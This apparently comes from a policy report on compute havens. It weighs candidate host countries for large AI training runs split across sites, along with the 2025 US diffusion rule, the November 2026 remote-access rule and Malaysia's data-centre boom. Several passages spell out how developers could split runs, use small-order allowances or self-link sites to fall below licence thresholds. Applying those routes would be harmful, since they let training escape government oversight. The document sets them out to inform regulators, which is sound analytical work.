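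product = 100 × (s₁/4)^(w₁/100) × (s₂/4)^(w₂/100) × … × (s₇/4)^(w₇/100).

With this method, a single zero makes the total zero, and a very low score lowers the total more than it would in a sum. The table shows both totals, followed by the sum under three other sets of weights: all seven equal, rules raised to 40, and price raised to 30. In the last two sets, the other weights shrink in proportion.

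| Country | Sum | Product | Equal weights | Rules at 40 | Price at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 79 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 72 |
| UAE | 75 | 72 | 71 | 75 | 69 |
| Saudi Arabia | 71 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Indonesia | 71 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Norway | 71 | 63 | 79 | 60 | 78 |
| Thailand | 70 | 69 | 68 | 71 | 66 |
| Brazil | 65 | 63 | 68 | 61 | 62 |
| Paraguay | 61 | 0 | 61 | 71 | 70 |
| Kazakhstan | 40 | 37 | 43 | 43 | 48 |

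Malaysia ranks first or ties for first in every column except the last, which gives electricity about three times the weight that the cost calculation supports. Kazakhstan comes last in every version of the ranking. These two placings are the reliable ones. The UAE is second in three of the five columns. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Thailand score too closely under the main weights for their order to be meaningful.

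Norway's rank changes the most, from a tie for first with equal weights to eighth when regulation has a weight of 40. A ranking that puts Norway first measures how attractive a country is for building data centres, which may be useful to an investor but is of little use to someone trying to identify where oversight is missing.

Events could affect the ranking as much as changes in the weights. If a long war lowered the UAE's grid and safety scores by one point each, its total would fall to about 68, below Indonesia and Thailand. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, which treats five countries as high-risk, could lower some of the chip scores. For example, if Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand each lost a point for chips, Malaysia would drop to 75 and tie with the UAE for first place.

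### Whether a split run lets weaker hosts in

Splitting a run mainly reduces the power each host must supply. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, provides about 1.5 million H100-equivalents from 1,246 megawatts, or roughly 0.85 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, the 38,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw 32 to 51 megawatts before cooling. If four countries split the run equally, each would need to supply 8 to 13 megawatts. A 10-megawatt hall would hold about 43 Vera Rubin racks.

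Many more places could connect a load of that size, and much sooner. A crude way to show the effect is to raise every country's grid score by one point and its capacity score by two, capping each at four, and recalculate the product.

| Country | Product, one site | Product, split run |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 71 | 83 |
| Malaysia | 77 | 82 |
| Saudi Arabia | 70 | 77 |
| Thailand | 69 | 76 |
| UAE | 72 | 72 |
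| Norway | 63 | 72 |
| Brazil | 63 | 71 |
| Paraguay | 0 | 71 |
| Kazakhstan | 37 | 50 |

Paraguay rises from excluded to level with Brazil because it has cheap power, no AI rules and halls that already have substations. The UAE gains nothing because its advantage is building very large sites quickly. Kazakhstan is still last, in large part because of its chip score. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips the developer has to buy, and a licence requirement applies to small orders much as it does to large ones.

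The safety scores may also matter less in a split run. Such a run can continue without one of its sites, so a developer might accept a riskier host as one of four than as the only one. The developer's tolerance for risk would still be limited, because the 43 racks in that small hall would cost over $300 million. With more sites, more landlords, utilities and officials would also know that something large is running.

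If split runs became practical at this scale, agreements with Malaysia and the UAE alone would achieve less, and governments would also have to deal with countries that have hardly any AI industry. That may be fairly easy if they start early. For example, Paraguay's state-owned utility supplies nearly all of the country's electricity, so the government could make reporting a condition of large power contracts before operators fill the mining halls with accelerators.

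## The country tiers of the 2025 United States AI diffusion rule

Every host country has to import its chips, and in January 2025 the United States tried to use that dependence to decide how much AI computing power each country could have. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced accelerators to any country, but the requirement was looser or stricter depending on the country. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the tiers never took effect. The text is still useful because it is probably the most detailed attempt by any government to limit where developers may train large models.

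### Who was in each group

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an archive of AI laws, lists 18 close allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers there needed no licence if their ultimate parent company was also headquartered in one of these countries or the United States. They only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on.

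The most restricted tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a United States arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would refuse them licences by default, and it would treat their companies the same way wherever they operated.

The middle group contained all other countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Of the nine possible host countries ranked above, all except Norway were in this group.

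### Limits on the middle group

The rule set its limits in TPP, and 15,840 TPP make one H100-equivalent. Each middle-group country could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse the rest. At the efficiency of the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, 50,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 42 megawatts, so the cap amounted to one medium-sized data centre. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

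Small orders needed no licence and didn't count toward the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, this way each calendar year. The rule defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

Companies that wanted more could apply to become approved data-centre operators, which the rule calls validated end users. A "universal" operator had to come from the United States or an allied country. One approval let it build in any country outside the embargoed group, but it could place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power in the middle group as a whole and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. American universal operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

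A "national" operator could be from any non-embargoed country, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its quota in each country rose every quarter, from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

The shares in the table below are for a universal operator that owns a million H100-equivalents.

| Limit | TPP or share | H100-equivalents | Applies to |
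|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Each country |
| Country cap with a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Each country |
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | Parent company, worldwide |
| National operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Company, in each country |
| National operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | Company, in each country |
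| National operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | Company, in each country |
| Universal operator, one middle-group country | 7% | 70,000 | Company, in each country |
| Universal operator, whole middle group | 25% | 250,000 | Company, worldwide |
| American universal operator, outside the US | 50% | 500,000 | Company, worldwide |

It is unclear which of two provisions in the rule would have applied to an order for a site in Malaysia from an American company that was not an approved operator. One provision presumes approval for companies from allied countries, apparently wherever they build, while the other caps exports to each middle-group country.

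Approved operators also had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, and let officials inspect their records there. National operators had to name their customers and explain how they could prove the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. These reports might have been more useful for finding compute havens than the caps on how much a country could host, because they would have given inspectors a list of sites, chips and customers to start from.

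### Model weights and rented computing power

The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives the initial threshold as 10^26 training operations. Sending such weights to another country required a licence, which BIS would refuse by default if the recipient came from outside the United States and its 18 allies. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A developer that trained a model entirely in countries without AI laws could therefore still need American permission to move it.

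DiLoCo sites exchange weight changes throughout training, so once a split run passed 10^26 operations, every exchange across a border might have needed a licence under the rule. Before then, the developer could have shared the weights freely.

The control didn't apply to models with published weights, or to closed models less capable than the best open one, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. The control also wouldn't have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

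For rented computing power, the rule relied mainly on a new "red flag", the 28th on a list BIS publishes of signs that an exporter should look harder at a customer. It applied to cloud companies that helped train a controlled model for a customer based outside the United States and the allied countries. Since the customer could easily send the finished weights abroad, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to do so. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A company that ignored the red flag risked becoming an accomplice to an illegal export.

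National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as an attempt to close a loophole, because the existing controls covered the delivery of chips but arguably not their rental. The approach was indirect, since the warning concerned what would happen to the weights after training, and a customer could address it by saying that the model would stay where it was.

Approved operators faced a much stricter condition. Without permission from BIS, they could not train a controlled model "in whole or in part" in a middle-group country, or rent out computing power to a company from such a country for that purpose. The words "in part" cover split runs, so an operator that did only a quarter of the training in a middle-group country would break the condition. Operators could still fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. For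 a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit is 2.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for an entire model.

### A buyer with sites in four countries

Suppose the rule had taken effect and a company based in Thailand wanted to train a closed model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It would need 60,000 H100s by the higher of the earlier estimates, and it plans to put 15,000 at each of its four sites, in Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and Paraguay.

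The small-order exception would hardly help. The four subsidiaries have the same parent, so they share one allowance of 1,700 chips a year. Even with three years' worth of chips, the run would take almost three years.

Ordinary licences would be far more useful. One site with 60,000 chips would exceed the country cap, but four sites with 15,000 each, in different countries, would use only 30 per cent of each country's cap. BIS would presume approval for all four if other buyers had left enough room under the caps. The cap therefore rewarded companies for splitting their chips across countries. BIS officials might have noticed the pattern, because each application had to include a purchase order and the total TPP, and they could have attached conditions to the licences. But the published limits didn't apply to the four sites' combined total.

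If all four governments had reached agreements with Washington, the company could also apply to be a national operator in each country. By 2027 its quotas would total 1.28 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than twenty such runs at once. The condition on advanced training would then forbid the run at every site unless BIS gave permission. It would not forbid a model of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the size in the earlier example of a developer selling in Europe.

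An American company with universal approval would need about 214,000 chips in total to put 15,000 in each country under the 7 per cent limit. To put 15,000 in each of four middle-group countries, or 60,000 altogether, it would need 240,000 under the 25 per cent limit. Adding more countries wouldn't raise the 25 per cent limit.

Splitting a run across countries therefore weakens limits on each country, but not limits that follow the company. Company limits depend on knowing who owns the buyer. Four unrelated companies would each have their own small-order allowance, and their 6,800 chips could together train a model of 10^25 FLOP in roughly 50 to 80 days. This may not have concerned BIS, which was focused on larger models, but it would concern a regulator using the European threshold.

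### The argument over the tiers

The rule was meant to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries while allowing chip sales for other uses almost everywhere. The White House said that the country must not "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". It also said the rule would simplify licensing, since most orders were small and would no longer need a licence. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers a further aim of making other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. None of these aims was to find out what developers train, and BIS would have learned a lot about chips under the rule but very little about the safety of any model.

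On the day the rule was released, Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle called it misguided and complained that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. A separate exception largely addressed that complaint by letting sellers export chips not designed or marketed for data centres to most of the world. Nvidia's commercial objection is more serious, because a country that can't buy enough American chips has a reason to help a Chinese supplier grow. In the short run, though, such a country could have bought few Chinese chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. The objection is therefore stronger for a cap meant to last many years than for one that covered 2025 to 2027.

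The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government wrote complex worldwide rules without formally consulting the industry and with poor market data. The White House had said the rule followed ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress and foreign allies. Both accounts may be true, since informal meetings don't give companies a draft to correct.

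Partner governments disliked being in the middle group. The European Commission said it was concerned that the rule limited some member states but not others, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. The EU is a single market, so a line between Germany and Poland made little commercial sense. Under the rule, Poland could have signed an agreement to double its cap, and Polish companies could have become national operators. Those options would have eased a chip shortage but done little to lessen the offence at being placed in a lower tier. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it cited the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to "second-tier status".

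ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also questions whether every middle-group country should have had the same allocation. With 50,000 H100-equivalents each, India would have had one for every 28,000 people and Paraguay one for every 140. Large countries could get around this because national quotas applied to each company, and India has many companies that could apply. The concern about compute havens applies to small countries, because one with hardly any AI industry would leave most of its cap unused, and a foreign developer could take it.

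Harithas objects to the reach of the system, which governed how many chips buyers could have, where they could put them and how they had to secure them. One answer is that a limit on numbers alone does not control where chips go after delivery. But the broader controls would have required BIS, an agency used to judging individual exports, to track chips around the world for years.

### The end of the rule and the Gulf agreements

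Carnegie Endowment (2024) had predicted that anything the Biden administration announced in its last months would have a limited effect. On 13 May 2025, BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

Since no company ever had to comply, nobody knows whether the caps would have worked, how many governments would have signed agreements, or whether buyers would have spread their orders over several countries as in the example. Data centre growth in Malaysia and the Gulf after May 2025 doesn't answer these questions, because it happened without the caps. Orders placed between January and May are hard to interpret, since some buyers may have been rushing to beat the deadline. The evidence about the politics is better. Ranking every country in the world offended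 friendly governments and the companies that would have had to apply the rule, and the next administration abandoned it four months after it was published.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed direct negotiations with individual governments over access to computing power as one possible replacement for the rule. Such negotiations were already under way. President Trump visited the Gulf the week of the announcement, and news reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, the country's leading AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Saudi Arabia's new state-owned AI company, Humain, announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

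In November 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first large licences, which allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each company could get roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents. The diffusion rule would have allowed an approved national operator 100,000 in one country by then, so these two buyers had negotiated about the same limit as the tiers would have set.

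The longer-term plans, however, would have been hard to fit under the 7 per cent limit. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the first 1.4 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could power about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. One American operator would have needed more than 23 million in total to put that many in the Emirates, which exceeds the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

Agreements of this kind can suit the host better than a uniform cap, and they let the US government ask for reports on large training runs. But each agreement covers only one country, so a developer with sites in four countries would deal with four sets of terms, some of which might not mention training.

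### From the China licences to formal repeal

The promised replacement was slow to arrive. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Meanwhile, the administration relaxed its policy on China itself. In January 2026, a new rule opened case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200. According to BIS, the rule covers chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The TPP limit is about 1.3 H100-equivalents per chip, which excludes the faster Blackwell generation. The rule gave Chinese companies a possible legal route to H200s, and so less reason to look for them abroad, but it did not reduce their reason to look for Blackwell chips there.

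In May 2026 it emerged that some Chinese companies might have found a way to get advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz attributes this to the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule, which had left companies unsure whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needed a licence. The confusion seems to come from the rule's text. It had rewritten an older provision on companies from embargoed countries so that it listed less powerful chips, apparently because the new worldwide licence requirement would cover the most powerful ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, someone reading the published regulations could conclude that nothing in force applied to a Blackwell chip in Malaysia. BIS responded with guidance that the licence requirement for such subsidiaries had existed since 2023 and still applied.

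In the same month, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Exporters therefore had to work out their duties from a valid but unenforced regulation, an older one that it had partly replaced, and a press release. This was a poor basis for controlling chips, and it gave anyone who wanted to ship to a doubtful buyer an argument for doing so.

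BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also put new limits on renting chips to companies from embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two pieces survived: an exception for chip manufacturing, and the provision that extends American control to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. The repeal removed the control on model weights, and with it the ban on training a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside allied countries, which depended on that control.

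## The November 2026 United States rule on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced accelerators in any data centre worldwide that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule requires a licence to send such chips to five countries with growing data-centre industries, and it repealed the country tiers. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the details may change because BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

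The rule matters for split runs because its size threshold applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", whereas Executive Order 14110 counted the chips in one data centre at a time.

### Renting chips before the rule

Export controls apply when goods cross a border or change hands, and neither happens when a programmer in Shanghai uses a chip in Malaysia over a network. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The agency still did not treat cloud services as exports in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not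 buy the best accelerators could rent them in another country.

Several Chinese companies have arranged to use chips outside China. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that if Chinese companies rented 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad, as reports suggest, China's supply of advanced computing power would rise by about 60 per cent. Like most of the recorded evidence, these cases concern export controls, not AI reporting rules.

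### The control on remote access

The remote-access control depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It covers Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the list in United States export regulations of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and Cuba. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced accelerator needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that gives a company headquartered in one of these places more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS will review applications case by case, so the control is not a ban.

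The requirement depends on what the supplier knows, but American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The rule also directs data centres, chip foundries and exporters to check whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own their customers. Suppliers can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign server because, as Morrison Foerster notes, the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

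The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer a year after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions".

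BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce because the same accelerators can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has uses for both. To apply the exemption properly, an operator would have to know what its customer's chips are computing, and a company that leases out a whole data hall may have no way to check.

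### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

One H100 has 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

At full speed, these chips perform 758 × 990 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. Real training runs achieve less. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rate is 3.0 × 10^17. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, which gives

3.0 × 10^17 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

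A customer at the threshold could therefore perform slightly less than 10^25 FLOP in a year, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training Covenant-72B, the volunteer-trained model, would take less than three weeks.

The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second, but its TPP stays the same because the number of bits halves. At the same utilisation, the year's total would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer could therefore exceed the European threshold for a model without exceeding the American threshold for a data centre.

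The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to just over four racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would cost a little over $20 million and draw about 0.6 megawatts before cooling. That is less than half of what the abandoned tiers would have let a buyer in the middle group import each year without a licence. Satellites can't pick out four racks, so BIS will depend on operators and chip sellers to tell it about customers near the threshold. In the reported deals, INF Tech's chips come to roughly seven times the threshold and Tencent's to more than 40 times.

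### Linked data centres

Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 300 H100s at each of four sites. Each site supplies about 4.8 million TPP, well below the threshold, but the four together supply 19 million. The company does not need a licence, but the site operators and their chip suppliers do if the sites are linked.

According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as linked if a network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, and the control applies to data centres wherever they are, so sites in four countries would presumably count together. Without the provision on linked data centres, the threshold would do little to restrict split runs. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 4,000 to 6,000 H100s, which six to eight sites could supply without any of them exceeding 12 million TPP.

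Some arrangements, such as WhiteFibre Continuum, clearly meet the definition. Continuum joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of leased fibre, and WhiteFibre presents them to customers as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

It's less clear whether the sites in a DiLoCo run count as linked. They train one model and each holds a full copy of it, which sounds like replicating data as a unified whole. But each site uses only its own chips, and in plain DiLoCo nobody moves work from a busy site to an idle one. If a network has to do all three things in the definition, a lawyer could argue that these sites are not linked. BIS would probably disagree, since the rule is meant to keep restricted companies from training advanced models on American chips, and a DiLoCo run would let them do that.

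The definition could also cover too much. Large cloud companies connect their data centres around the world and back up data across them. On a broad reading, all of a company's sites would be linked, and small Chinese customers in a dozen countries might together put it over the threshold. That depends on whether BIS counts each customer separately. Its explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether a hundred customers with eight H100s each would need a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve restricted customers separate from the rest, and urges the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up sites.

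The provision looks weakest when the customer links the sites itself. If the company in Shenzhen rented from four unrelated operators and ran the software that kept the copies of its model in sync, each operator would see only a tenant with 300 chips and some outside traffic, and might not know enough to need a licence. Someone would have to compare the operators' customer lists to find the total. Regulators face the same problem when they try to verify a developer's own report of a split run.

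### The five named countries

The second control depends on where the chips are going. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone there will pass them on illegally. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

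Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company with a site in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer there.

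The table shows how the two controls apply to newly exported chips in five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Remote-access control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese operator rents 2,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese company | Licence | Does not apply |
| Malaysian operator rents 300 H100s at one unlinked site in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Below threshold | Licence |
| American company installs 15,000 H100s in Malaysia for its own use | Does not apply | Exempt, with reports |
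| American company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Licence | Exempt, with reports |
| Thai company installs 15,000 H100s in Paraguay for its own use | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Of the nine possible host countries ranked earlier, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are now on this list, and the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan already needed licences. Of the remaining two, Norway and Paraguay, only Norway monitors its data centres. Paraguay could host part of a split run, and the new control gives buyers who want to avoid licences a reason to consider it. The Commerce Department could respond by adding Paraguay to the list, which would probably be faster than writing another rule.

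The monthly reports may be useful for more than export control. They should give BIS a running record of the accelerators that American companies install in five major host countries, which is a good starting point for anyone who later needs to know where training could take place.

### The warning to host governments

A licence requires the exporter, Nvidia or a reseller, to satisfy BIS before the chips leave, and it doesn't require the host government to do anything. Once the chips are in place, though, only the host government has direct power over the site.

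The rule therefore also contains a warning to hosts. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and BIS lists the consequences that it will consider:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system
- Entity List designations for foreign companies and people involved in evasion
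- temporary bans on exports to them

The Entity List is a public list of foreign companies and people who need a licence to receive American goods. The last two measures punish whoever took part in the evasion, but import restrictions would also hurt a host country's furniture makers and rubber exporters, who would probably complain to their government. That gives the host a reason to check its data centres even if it doesn't care who uses American chips.

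The approach resembles the blacklists that pushed tax havens and money-laundering centres to change their laws. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that protects a smuggler clearly tolerates it, but it's less clear whether a government does if it employs too few inspectors or has no law that lets it ask who a tenant's owners are. The department has also promised only to "consider" consequences, and it may be reluctant to start a trade dispute with Brazil over a few thousand chips.

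Even a host that takes the warning seriously would mainly check whether its tenants have Chinese owners or pass chips on to others. The warning gives it no reason to ask a local or European tenant how large a model it is training. Hosts may comply as literally as tax havens did in 2009, when the G20 counted the treaties they signed.

### Supporters and critics

Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a bill on remote access, told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the United States won't let a Chinese company own 10,000 accelerators in Shanghai, it makes little sense to let the company use 10,000 in Malaysia. Renting is not quite as good as owning, however, because the operator can cut off the company's access.

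Lawyers have mainly questioned what the rule implies about past conduct. BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, but Morrison Foerster says it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The agency's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support the lawyers. As late as July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) said Washington was concerned about countries that could use these chips lawfully. An operator that built a data centre for Chinese customers in 2024 could point to that published advice, and punishing the operator now would be unfair.

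BIS's authority to regulate remote access is also uncertain. The statute behind the rule lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but it doesn't mention remote access. The rule therefore controls the delivery and use of the chip, and the rental only indirectly. That works for new chips and probably for new customers. It is more doubtful for a data centre where the chips and customers have stayed the same since before November, because nothing has been exported or transferred. This may be why BIS uses the rule to threaten such operators with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly has the authority to impose.

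Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the matter by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still before Congress in July. The bill could cover much more than the rule. IAPS points out that the House version appears to include software that customers use over the internet, which would in effect let BIS decide who may use a finished AI model.

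The rule has also drawn criticism because another department wrote it instead of BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before. BIS staff will now have to explain to cloud companies what the other department meant by "linked".

The governments most affected have reacted cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply and asked Washington how the rule treats services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The week before, Singapore had confirmed that it was looking into servers that may have been sent on from Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysian projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies may be at risk.

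### Enforcement since November

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, BIS filed an order adding seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. They now need a licence for every item covered by American export regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place.

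The listings concern the risk that chips will physically go to the wrong buyer, and BIS could have made them without the new rule, so they don't test the remote-access control. But they suggest that pressure on hosts can work quickly. Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise all data-centre operators not to host or serve the listed companies (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

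Listing a company doesn't automatically cover its subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule in 2025 that would extend the restrictions to affiliates, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. For now BIS has to name each subsidiary, as it did with Megaspeed's units in Malaysia and Thailand, and a company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could list it.

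The remote-access control will probably get its first real test after 17 February, when operators with existing Chinese customers must have a licence or risk losing access to new chips.

### Developers and runs outside the rule

The Thai company in the earlier example wanted to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 60,000 H100s, divided equally among Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and Paraguay. The company's headquarters are not in a listed country, so the remote-access control doesn't apply, however closely the company links the sites. It would need licences for the chips in the first three countries but not for those in Paraguay. If it could find enough electricity in Paraguay, it could put all 60,000 chips there without a licence.

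An American developer would have even less to do. It could use sites in all four countries without a licence and would appear in the monthly reports only for those in Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Data centres inside the United States also seem to fall outside the remote-access control, because their chips are not exported. The unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have closed part of this gap. The rule does not cover chips made without American technology either.

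Most importantly for AI oversight, the rule does not require companies to report training runs. Before approving the licences, BIS might ask the Thai company what it planned to do with 45,000 accelerators. But the company would not have to tell anyone when training began, how much compute the model used or what safety tests it had passed.

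## Malaysia's data centre boom and its response to chip diversion

Malaysia offers the fullest record of how a host country responds when a more powerful government objects to its data centres' customers. It came first in the ranking of nine possible hosts. Until July 2025, American AI chips could leave Malaysia without a special permit. In November 2026 its government faced both the new American rule on remote access and a scandal over a cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By then the trade minister was considering a law that would require data-centre developers to declare how many chips they bring in.

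### Why data centres came to Johor

Much of the boom has taken place in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore has long been South-east Asia's main data-centre hub because of its submarine cables and banks, but it has little land and imports nearly all of its fuel. In 2019 its government stopped approving new data centres, and by 2020 the existing ones used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. The government lifted the pause in 2022 but rationed new capacity. In 2023 four winning bidders shared about 80 megawatts, so anyone who wanted a large site had to look elsewhere.

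Johor had cheap land near the Singapore border and spare grid power. Fibre-optic lines connect it to Singapore's submarine cables with very little delay, so a bank in Singapore can use a server in Johor almost as if it were in the city. The federal government offered tax allowances for capital spending on data centres, and in 2023 the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, opened a fast track that aimed to connect them in about a year. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, adds that the region was also politically attractive because its governments professed neutrality and were eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing.

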